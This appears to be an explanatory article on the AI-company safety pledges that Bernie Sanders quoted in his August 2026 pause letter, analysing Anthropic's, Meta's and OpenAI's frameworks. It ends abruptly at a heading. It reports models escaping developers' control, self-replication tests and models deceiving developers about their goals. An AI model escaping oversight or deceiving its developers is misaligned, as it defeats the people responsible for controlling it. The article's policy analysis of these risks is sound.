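# The company safety pledges quoted in Bernie Sanders' August 2026 AI pause letter

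## The letter and its argument

On August 10, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of three American AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and asked them to pause AI development. As part of his case, he quoted one promise from each company, published in 2023 or 2025, and called their conduct "a betrayal of your own stated commitments".

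Sanders began the two-page letter with recent events. Researchers had used AI to create new viruses, and all three companies had reported models that escaped their control. He then cited a statement in which AI workers called for a way to slow the technology down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed it, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders wrote that the companies were nevertheless "still racing ahead" and spending tens of billions of dollars on a technology that nobody fully understands.

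After the three quotations, Sanders made his demand: "In the interest of humanity, stand by your words. Pause AI development." He did not say how long the pause should last, what would end it, or which kinds of AI work it should cover. It was a larger request than his earlier ones. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to freeze the building of new data centers until safeguards exist, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026).

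Sanders closed by warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. In *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, the first report of the letter, Axios gave such legislation little chance in the sitting Congress. But on September 3, Sanders's office announced a bill to pause the development of increasingly powerful AI.

### What a safety framework is

All three quotations come from safety frameworks. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do once a model has them. Companies give these documents names such as "scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that at least 12 companies had such a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

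METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Meta, agreed to publish their own frameworks. They also agreed, in words quoted by the UK government, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, in an extreme case, they could not bring its risks below the limits they had set.

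One dangerous capability listed in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is giving people with only basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models for this capability during development and again before release. A threshold is the level at which a capability becomes serious enough to call for a response. Once a model reaches this one, OpenAI promises to protect it against theft, and to have measures against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. Such protections are called safeguards, a term that also covers monitoring a model's behavior and limiting who may use it for what.

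Development means training, testing and improving a model. Deployment means putting it to use, whether by the public or only by the company's own staff, which is called internal deployment. Many safeguards concern deployment, because a model that nobody uses cannot help anyone carry out an attack. But some dangers arise before any release. In its first framework, Anthropic (2023) called these containment risks and gave two examples. A thief might steal a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape by itself during internal use. Keeping the model off the market would not prevent either, so a company worried about containment risks has to consider whether to continue training it.

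Promises to stop development are rarer than promises to protect a released model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time. All twelve contained safeguards for deployment, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had both kinds of halting condition, so Sanders was right to look for a promise to stop in their frameworks.

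### The three quotations

Sanders attached a year to each quotation but did not name the documents.

In the Anthropic quotation, which Sanders dated to 2023, the company promises to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to scale outstrips its "ability to comply with. . . safety procedures." The ellipsis is his. The quotation comes from the second page of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0, which took effect on September 19, 2023. "Scaling" there means making AI systems more capable, through more computing power in training or better algorithms. Anthropic repeated the commitment in nearly the same words in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, and called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

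For 2025, Sanders quoted Meta's pledge that "we will stop development" if a frontier AI model "is assessed to have reached the critical risk threshold" and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable models of the day. The sentence appears in both the introduction and the section on risk thresholds of the Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) published that February. Meta sorted its models into three tiers of risk. It would release a model in the moderate tier, hold back one in the high tier, and stop developing one in the critical tier.

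Sanders also listed OpenAI's pledge under 2025. He quoted only the fragments "halt further development" and "critical", and paraphrased the rest as a promise that if AI ever crossed such a threshold, the company would stop until it had strong safeguards. Both fragments come from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025. The phrase "halt further development" appears three times in a table there, once each for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). Each time, it is the response to the higher of two thresholds, called Critical.

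### The argument in steps

Sanders did not lay out his reasoning formally. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. Each company promised to stop under a stated condition.
2. The promise still stands.
3. The condition is met.
4. The company has not stopped.

If all four hold, the company is breaking its word. Sanders concluded that it should therefore pause AI development.

Sanders uses the quotations to support premise 1. For premise 3, he wrote, "That moment is here. AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold" (capitals in the original), and added that the head of the CIA had compared AI models to "digital nuclear weapons". He supports premise 4 with the remark that the companies are racing ahead. He did not mention that OpenAI had slowed the release of its next model, Astra, days earlier.

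The letter never states premise 2. Sanders reported what the companies "said" in 2023 and 2025 and asked them to stand by it, which assumes that the promises had not lapsed in between. The argument needs this assumption because a company that openly withdraws a promise may deserve criticism for doing so, but does not break the promise by what it does afterwards. The assumption was open to doubt, since METR found provisions for later changes in all twelve of the frameworks it compared. By April 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.1, and Meta had replaced its framework with a new one, in which the corresponding sentence no longer contains the words "stop development".

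Premise 3 has a different problem. Sanders used a single statement about "AI capabilities" in general to satisfy three different conditions. His phrase "critical threshold" resembles the terms that Meta and OpenAI used, but both companies tied those terms to what a particular model can do. Anthropic's 2023 condition has no critical threshold and depends on how fast the company makes its models more capable compared with how well it keeps up with the safety procedures they require. Evidence that a model is very powerful would go some way toward meeting Meta's or OpenAI's condition if the model were that company's own, but it would not show that Anthropic had fallen behind on its procedures.

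The charge of betrayal is one of Sanders' two reasons for a pause. He first called the companies' race "absurd, irresponsible and extremely dangerous," then added that it was "also" a betrayal. A reader could accept either reason without the other. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated, for example, could still find that a company had failed to do what it promised.

The betrayal charge raises three separate questions: whether Sanders copied the words correctly, whether they keep their original meaning in his letter, and whether they apply to the facts of August 2026. He copied Meta's words accurately but ended the quotation with a full stop after "stop development", where Meta's sentence continues "and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Whether he kept the meaning depends on what that table prescribes. Even a faithful quotation would not show whether Meta had a model in the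 critical tier.

### How the press described the quotations

Most early reports left out these distinctions. Axios wrote that each company had said it would stop or pause if its systems became "too risky to safely control", and The Next Web used almost the same description on the same day. The description fairly summarizes the general worry behind the frameworks, but none of the three quoted promises has that condition. Someone who read only the Axios version might well conclude that a model escaping its developer's control would by itself trigger all three.

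Other reports changed who had made the pledges or what they had promised. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders warns of AI disaster and calls for nationwide pause on development* (2026) attributed the statements to the chief executives personally, although Sanders had attributed them to the companies and they come from company policies. It also called his demand a "nationwide pause", but the letter is a request to three firms. ThePrint's *Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg to halt AI development* (2026) merged the pledges into a single promise to pause at a "critical-risk threshold", a condition that Anthropic's 2023 sentence does not contain. TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were contradicting their commitments to responsible development, but did not quote any of those commitments.

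Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙), in *美参议员桑德斯致信OpenAI、Anthropic和Meta* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, correctly identified the sources as published safety policies and described them as the core of Sanders' argument. But Bao summarized Anthropic's pledge as a promise to delay or suspend deployment, omitting the pause in scaling, which is the part of the pledge that concerns development.

TechRepublic's *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development* (2026) followed the letter most closely. It reprinted the Anthropic quotation in full, including the ellipses. It paraphrased the other two but kept their qualifications that the risk could not be mitigated (Meta) and that adequate safeguards were missing (OpenAI). It also asked what exactly would trigger a pause and who would decide, which the letter leaves open.

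The Next Web, whose report appeared before any of the companies had replied publicly, observed that their commitments were "conditional on internal risk thresholds rather than on a letter from a senator". The companies' frameworks support this. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Meta, senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies also reserved this judgment for themselves, saying they would develop a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

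How far this protects a company from Sanders' charge depends on the wording of its promise. Meta promised to stop if a model "is assessed" to have reached the critical threshold. Read literally, this requires nothing until someone makes that assessment, and the framework gives the task to Meta. OpenAI required safeguards during development if a model "reaches" its Critical threshold. A model can reach a level of ability before its maker notices or admits it, and an outsider with good evidence could argue that this had happened. The outsider would still have to show first that the company's own assessment was wrong or overdue, and Sanders did not discuss any company's assessment of any model in the letter.

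## Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling

Sanders took his first quotation from the middle of a longer sentence. In the full sentence, Anthropic says that because it commits to follow its "ASL scheme", it also commits to pause scaling and/or delay deployment if its ability to scale outstrips its "ability to comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a numbered tier that pairs a level of dangerous capability with the safeguards it requires.

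The ellipsis in the letter replaces a single word, "the". Sanders then ended the quotation at "safety procedures" without indicating that four more words follow, which specify which procedures count. The original mentions ASLs both before and after the passage he quoted, so a reader of the letter would not learn that they exist.

Without the omitted words, the promise looks broader than it was, because "safety procedures" could mean any precaution that an AI company takes. If a model broke out of its test environment, that would seem to show that the company was failing to follow its procedures, and so trigger the promise. Under the full sentence, the promise depends on whether Anthropic has the measures listed for the level that matches the model's capabilities. If it has them, an accident does not by itself require a pause. If it lacks one, it must pause or delay even if nothing has gone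 wrong, which is not clear from the shortened quotation.

Still, calling this a distortion would be harsh, since Anthropic shortened the condition in much the same way. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote of pausing if scaling outstripped its ability to comply with "the necessary safety procedures", although it had explained the levels a few paragraphs earlier. In its statement to the British government, Anthropic first gave the condition with the words "for the corresponding AI Safety Level" and later without them.

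Sanders moved further from Anthropic's wording in September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), his office described the condition as technology that "outpaces its own guardrails", which makes it about the company's technology rather than the company itself.

### The AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modeled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels correspond to a greater risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy does not cover lesser harms such as bias and misinformation. Each level requires containment measures before Anthropic trains or stores a model at that level,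 and deployment measures before anyone, including Anthropic's staff, uses it.

A chess program is ASL-1 and needs no special measures. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities. For example, it might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but not reliably enough to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. The containment measures required Anthropic to test for signs of ASL-3 and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, against opportunistic attackers. The deployment measures were mostly things Anthropic already did, such as publishing a description of each model and training its models to refuse harmful requests.

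A model reaches ASL-3 if it has either of two capabilities:

- It substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible.
- It shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

A capability counts even if it emerges only after further work costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not keep it out of ASL-3, because someone who stole the weights could almost certainly undo that training within the same budget.

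For the second capability, Anthropic sketched a test of five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. They include writing a program that spreads to undefended machines on a small network and adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the test's threshold if it passes at least half of them. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders. It had not yet published a test for misuse and was developing one with biosecurity experts.

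The containment measures for ASL-3 mostly concern theft. Attackers without a state's resources should be unlikely to steal the model's weights, and states should be able to steal them only at significant expense. Before deployment, world-class experts must try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from the model with all its protections switched on. Anthropic also promised to detect misuse automatically and to log its own employees' use of such a model, keeping the records for at least 30 days.

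Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, promising only to define it before first training an ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a major area such as cyberattacks, might replicate itself in the real world, or might greatly speed up a malicious AI program. So for the most dangerous models, "the corresponding ASL" referred to procedures that Anthropic had not yet written. Anthropic had to write them in time, but the 2023 document did not specify how demanding they would be.

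Even the levels that Anthropic did define were open to dispute. In *Responsible Scaling*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with British government guidance. They objected that experts could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial or significant increase in risk, so outsiders could not verify whether a model had crossed the threshold. They proposed numerical limits like those in other hazardous industries, where the most lenient limit they found for accidents killing at least 1,000 people was one in 10,000 years. By their reading, Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 criterion for misuse would apply only once the risk from AI equaled the risk from other sources. For biological weapons, one estimate puts the risk from other sources above 1 percent a year, more than 100 times the most lenient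 industrial limit.

### Pausing training or delaying deployment

Read alone, "and/or" seems to let Anthropic choose between pausing scaling and delaying deployment. The company could then keep training stronger models, hold back their release, and claim to have kept its promise.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place. The promise therefore requires Anthropic to pause training if it lacks containment measures. If it lacks only deployment measures, it has to delay deployment but may go on training until the model approaches the next capability level.

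METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on the policy, and explained the reasoning a week after its publication in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It argued that a developer that cannot stop users from getting such help should not deploy the model, even internally. If the developer cannot prevent the model from being stolen, METR argued, withholding it is not enough, and the developer should avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

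Sanders kept the "and/or" when he quoted the promise, but he asked for a pause in development, which only the containment half of the promise supports. To show that the 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause, he would have needed evidence about the company's containment measures, mainly its security against theft. Evidence that a released model was easy to misuse would have supported only a delay in deployment.

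### From a test result to a pause

The policy's procedure for applying the promise began when a model passed one of the tests for the next level. Anthropic meant these tests for dangerous abilities as early warnings, so passing one was a cause for concern. Anthropic's required next steps depended on how ready it was and on what it learned about the model.

| Case | Situation | Required response | When work may resume |
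|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic already has the containment measures for the next level | Make sure they are active | As soon as they are active |
| 2 | Anthropic does not have them yet | Pause training and analyze how much risk the model presents | Depends on the analysis |
| 2a | The test was too cautious, and the model is not close to the next level | Write new tests and amend the policy | After the amendment |
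| 2b | The model is close to the next level | Keep training paused | Once the policy defines the next level and its containment measures are in place |
| 2c | The model passed the next level during training | Lock down the weights at once, decide whether to delete them, investigate the failure and amend the policy | No separate condition |
| 2d | A model already in use turns out to be capable of passing the tests | Stop deployment to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks | No separate condition |

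The pause that Sanders quoted corresponds most closely to case 2b. A test result triggers the pause, which has no fixed length. If Anthropic prepares the measures early enough, case 1 applies and training hardly stops. If the measures depend on unsolved research, the pause could last for years. Anthropic acknowledged that complying with higher levels "may sometimes require research or technical breakthroughs".

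Under Case 2a, Anthropic can resume training without new safeguards if it concludes that its own test was too sensitive. It must first confirm that the model is not close to the next level, and its board of directors must approve the amendment.

Much of Anthropic's work would also continue during a pause. The company would develop the missing measures while customers kept access to the current tier of models, which would already have passed their safety evaluations. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model from the market, even if the model proved more capable than the company had thought (case 2d). In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly.

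### How far training could overshoot

Serious tests take time and may require extra training of the model, so Anthropic could not run them continuously. It promised to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so a better algorithm raises it even when the hardware does no extra work.

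A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic designed the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the next level. It called this gap a safety buffer.

Suppose a model would reach ASL-3 at 600 units of effective compute. The tests should then give a warning from 100 units upward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again after a fourfold increase, at 396 units. The second test gives a warning, but effective compute can then grow by only about half (600/396 ≈ 1.5) before the model reaches ASL-3. A test at exactly 100 units would have left the full sixfold margin. In general, a test at *k* times the 100-unit threshold leaves a margin of 6/*k*, where *k* is between 1 and 4.

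Anthropic needed the leftover margin because it planned to let training continue during tests. If effective compute accumulates at a steady rate, going from 396 to 600 units takes about half as long as going from zero to 396. A model that had trained for 60 days when the test began would reach ASL-3 about a month later, and Anthropic would have to finish the test and stop the run before then.

The calculation depends on the estimate of the buffer. If the tests reacted at one-third of the dangerous level instead of one-sixth, the model in the example would reach ASL-3 at 300 units, and the test at 396 would come too late. Case 2c covers such mistakes. Anthropic chose the pass mark of half the tasks in its replication test with the buffer in mind, but published no calculation connecting that mark to a sixfold difference in compute. It also acknowledged that nobody could yet establish an upper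 limit on what a model can do. As an example of how easily a test can fall short, Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited researchers' finding that a language model performed better when offered a $300,000 tip.

### Aims and exceptions

Anthropic wrote that its goal with the pause was to make the use of dangerous models safe, "not to prohibit development of these models". In the announcement, it compared the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before they go on sale. It presented the pause as an incentive to solve the safety problem, because doing so would allow scaling to continue.

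The promise had one exception. In an emergency, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially if "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" were scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make the case publicly as far as possible.

METR had suggested a wider exception. A developer could continue scaling if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR's exception could cover a race among ordinary companies, whereas Anthropic's was for something closer to a wartime emergency and would not have covered losing ground to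 OpenAI or Meta.

### How binding the promise was

To support the promise, Anthropic committed to managing its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay between training and deployment. Anderson-Samways and colleagues considered this valuable because a delay could be very expensive, and a company that had not prepared for one would be less willing to stop. They recommended that other companies also adopt the pause commitment, which Anthropic had called perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

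Amodei, to whom Sanders addressed the letter, explained the promise in similar terms at the British government's AI summit in November 2023. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* states that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until certain safeguards were in place. Amodei called the policy a formal directive of Anthropic's board and said that missing its deadlines should directly affect whether the company could continue training.

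In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on a later version of the policy at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing to pause on its own, and said "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he said the policy had always contained language about revising key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

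Version 1.0 gives little support to that last claim. Its nearest equivalent is the emergency exception, and a footnote on how to measure risk is evidence against the claim. In that footnote, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a rival's release of a catastrophically dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same.

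Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, so he is a good source on their general purpose. But he did not join Anthropic full-time until January 2025, whereas Amodei said that he had written several drafts of the 2023 policy from scratch. Amodei's account of what Anthropic meant at the time therefore deserves more weight, and it agrees with the policy's text. Sanders was right that Anthropic had promised to pause under a stated condition, and the promise did not depend on what its competitors did.

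The promise's main weakness was that Anthropic could change it. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy gave the trust no veto. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the five trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust's real power was to elect directors, at first one of five and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

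Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, concluded that the policy did not strictly require a pause. In a review posted under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, he pointed out that Anthropic could end a pause by changing the policy to require fewer safeguards. He doubted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would prevent this. When he wrote, the trust had appointed only one of the three directors it was entitled to appoint.

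Greenblatt's objection shows that the promise could not guarantee a pause, but the promise still constrained Anthropic. The company had committed to recording every change in the published policy before acting on it. While the 2023 text was in force, Anthropic could not lower its requirements and continue training without first publishing the weaker version, which critics could compare with the old one.

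## Meta's 2025 promise to stop development

Sanders accurately quoted Meta's promise to stop development but left out its reference to a table of measures. In that table, Meta explained what it meant by stopping, including how work on the model could resume.

In the table, Meta gave each risk tier a test, a limit on access and a response. The tests refer to threat scenarios, Meta's term for ways someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe. They also refer to uplift, which is how much a model helps someone carry out such a scenario.

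| Tier | Test | Who has access | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | A small number of experts | Stop development |
| High | The model gives significant uplift toward a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | A core research team | Do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate levels |
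| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Depends on the release plan | Release |

Meta could keep training a model in the High tier even if it was too dangerous to publish. The ban on releasing such a model was also narrower than it appears in the table. Meta defined release to include internal use, but later in the framework it ruled out only external release.

### The catastrophes on Meta's list

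Meta began with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked backward to the threat scenarios that might produce them. It listed six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical and biological weapons:

- a fully automated break-in to a corporate network that follows best security practice
- automated discovery and exploitation of serious, unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them
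- widespread economic damage through automated fraud
- the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, comparable to known ones, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people

The threat scenarios are somewhat more specific. For the software outcome, a model would have to find and exploit flaws that take teams of human experts a month or more on average, and do so quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta withheld the individual steps because it was still deciding how to balance transparency and security.

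To get on the list, an outcome had to meet four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** Nobody can bring about the outcome with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same level of skill.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The harm is immediate, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

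Meta also reserved the right to remove outcomes that no longer met the criteria. For example, if another company's model made an attack commonplace, the outcome would no longer be net new.

Meta's list did not include loss of control. All of its scenarios concern people misusing a model, and the framework mentions deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable. METR reports that Naver and xAI already covered loss of control, and that Google DeepMind covered models that deceive their developers about their goals. Meta said it kept its list short to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) objected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Meta had not shown which of its four criteria the excluded risks failed to meet.

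Sanders' letter opens with models escaping their developers' control, a risk that Meta's 2025 framework did not cover. Under that framework, an escape like the one Meta reported in 2026 would not by itself put a model in the critical tier. The hacking ability that made the escape possible might, if an attacker could use it to carry out one of the listed scenarios. Meta added loss of control only in the replacement framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

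### The two conditions for stopping

In its glossary, Meta explained that a model uniquely enables a threat scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". On a literal reading, a Meta model that could guide an attacker through a break-in would not be critical if a rival's public model could do so equally well, because without it the attacker would use the rival's model.

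The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asked in the week the framework appeared whether a model would still count as critical if another model could enable the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could also design the weapon. The glossary suggests that another model would rule out the critical tier. Human experts would do so only if the attackers in the scenario could get their help.

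Meta also included other companies' models in the baseline it used to measure uplift. An uplift study compares people attempting a task with the new model to a control group using existing resources, which Meta defines to include "existing AI models". A rival's dangerous release would therefore make Meta's next model look less dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy had ruled out such a baseline.

The other condition was that Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A model might meet this condition if Meta planned to publish its weights, but not if Meta planned to offer it only through its own apps. Once the weights are published, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot recall the copies. In its own apps, Meta can filter requests and block users.

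This let Meta avoid stopping development by choosing a narrower deployment. In the extreme case, it could limit a model to a few researchers, leaving theft and misuse by insiders as the main risks. Such a restriction would still have been difficult for Meta, which called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership in *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), its announcement of the framework. The announcement presented the framework as a guide to decisions about releasing models and did not mention stopping development.

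### What stopping meant

The part of the sentence that Sanders omitted leads to a promise that was easier to trigger than the one he quoted. In the table, Meta promised to pause development as soon as a model "appears to" uniquely enable a threat scenario. It did not first have to establish that it could not mitigate the risk. During the pause, it would take four steps:

1. Reduce the risk to moderate levels as far as possible.
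2. Investigate whether other barriers still prevent the catastrophe.
3. If there are other barriers, add them to the framework as new threat scenarios and reassess the model.
4. If there are none, keep looking for mitigations, and do not develop the model further until it has identified adequate ones.

The search for other barriers makes sense because each threat scenario covers only one of the steps needed for a catastrophe. For example, a model might teach someone the laboratory work needed for a weapon while the materials remained out of reach. The scenario would no longer be enough to cause the catastrophe, and Meta could move the model to the High tier after updating the framework. Training could then resume even though the model was as capable as before.

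The last step forbade Meta to "further develop the model". It did not mention the company's other models, so Meta could continue to train and release those. The stop had no time limit, but Meta could lift it once it had identified adequate mitigations, and Meta did not define "adequate".

Some work would have to continue even on the stopped model. Meta defined development as training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model before release, so a literal stop would forbid the fine-tuning that Meta listed among its mitigations and the tests it needed for a reassessment. The promise is more sensibly read as allowing Meta to study the model and make it safer, but not more capable.

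In the meantime, Meta would protect the model against theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" allowed Meta to weigh the cost of security even for its most dangerous models.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose Meta is training a model whose weights it plans to publish. An early version has the biology knowledge that Meta associates with its fourth outcome, the spread of known weapons to people with little skill. Meta runs an uplift study in which people with little laboratory training attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

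If the people using the model do no better than the control group, the model is in the Moderate tier and Meta can release it. If they do much better but still cannot finish the work, the model is in the High tier, and Meta keeps it from the public but can continue training it. If they finish the work and the control group cannot, the model appears to uniquely enable the scenario, and Meta pauses development.

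Now suppose Meta can mitigate the risk by giving up its plan to publish the weights and offering the model only through its own apps, with a filter for dangerous requests. Expert testers try to get useful help past the filter and fail. Meta concludes that the remaining risk is moderate, releases the model in the apps and resumes training. It would have kept its promise, though the pause might have lasted only a few weeks.

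In the other case, the testers get past every filter, and Meta finds no way to deploy the model while controlling the risk. Meta then looks for other barriers, such as a restricted material that small groups still could not obtain. If it finds one, it adds the barrier to the framework and moves the model to the High tier. Training resumes, but Meta still cannot release the model externally. If it finds no such barrier, development of the model remains stopped.

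A competitor could also change the result. If another company released an equally helpful model and Meta repeated its study, the control group would have access to that model. The difference between the groups might disappear, and Meta's model could drop to the moderate tier without any change to the model.

### How Meta would assess a model

Meta would first compare a planned model with similar existing ones, then test an early version for the capabilities that each threat scenario requires. If the model lacked them, training would continue; otherwise, Meta would test whether the model could enable the scenario.

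Meta had no numerical pass marks or fixed set of tests because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Its staff would weigh the evidence, with outside experts "where appropriate", and a leadership team would decide whether to release the model. Meta said it typically repeated its tests as a model neared or completed training. Unlike Anthropic, it set no fixed schedule, so a model could become dangerous well before Meta tested it again.

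Stelling and colleagues accepted that a permanent set of metrics might be impossible, but argued that Meta should publish the tests and thresholds it was using at the time and choose cautious values until it had better ones. Without published thresholds, an outsider who suspected that a model was critical had no figure to check it against.

The Center for AI Policy also criticized Meta's initial tests for looking for all the capabilities that a scenario requires, because a model that helped with only one important step might escape stronger safeguards. The objection is sound for the Critical tier, since an attacker might get the missing capabilities from another tool. It is weaker for the High tier, where Meta could use an uplift study to test whether partial help made a significant difference.

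### Reception in 2025

Reviewers disagreed about the framework partly because they judged different things. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave Meta 50 percent for its policy on halting development, the highest score on that criterion. They called Meta the only company with both a clear commitment to stop and a clear process for deciding when.

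Meta's marks for its safeguards were much lower. It received 10 percent for describing how well its deployment safeguards had to work, because it promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate", and 10 percent for its containment measures, which it described only in general terms. An outsider could therefore understand how Meta would stop development, but couldn't predict what would lead it to resume.

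Eight experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). They gave Meta's safety framework a D+ and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+. The institute noted that only Meta had thresholds based on outcomes, but said Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high and left unclear who had the authority to decide. This doesn't contradict SaferAI's praise, because a company can describe clearly how it will stop development and still make stopping very unlikely.

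There is a good case for judging models by outcomes. Many capabilities have both harmful and beneficial uses, as Meta pointed out. A model with expert knowledge of biology could help medical researchers as well as attackers, and a rule based on the knowledge alone would restrict both. Meta also argued that outcomes make more durable thresholds, because the disasters a company wants to prevent change less than the technology does. Outsiders can also ask definite questions about outcomes, such as whether a small group could now break into a well-protected network, which is easier to discuss than the "substantial" increase in risk in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

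The drawback is that whether a model reaches the critical threshold depends on much more than the model. To show that a Meta model had reached it, Sanders would have had to establish what attackers could do without the model, which other models they could use and whether Meta could control the risk under its planned deployment. Meta could have judged by outcomes with a less strict test. It could have kept the same six catastrophes and promised to stop if a model contributed substantially to one of them, whether or not another model could do the same.

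## OpenAI's 2025 promise to halt further development

Sanders paraphrased OpenAI as promising to halt until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI set an easier condition in the table from which he took the words "halt further development", where it promised to halt "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

Specifying a safeguard means writing down what it must be, which can happen months before anyone installs it. Going by the table alone, OpenAI could resume work on a dangerous model as soon as it had finished writing the specification, before any of the safeguards were running.

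A less natural reading of the sentence is that OpenAI must have safeguards of some specified kind. "Would meet" fits a plan better than a working system, and in the cybersecurity row OpenAI wrote of specifying "standards", which are something a company writes.

The layout of the table helps explain the wording. The last column lists the safeguards for each threshold. For High, the lower threshold, OpenAI could refer readers to an appendix of security controls and protections against misuse. It had no such appendix for Critical, so in that column it promised to halt further development until it had written one.

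### Having the safeguards in place

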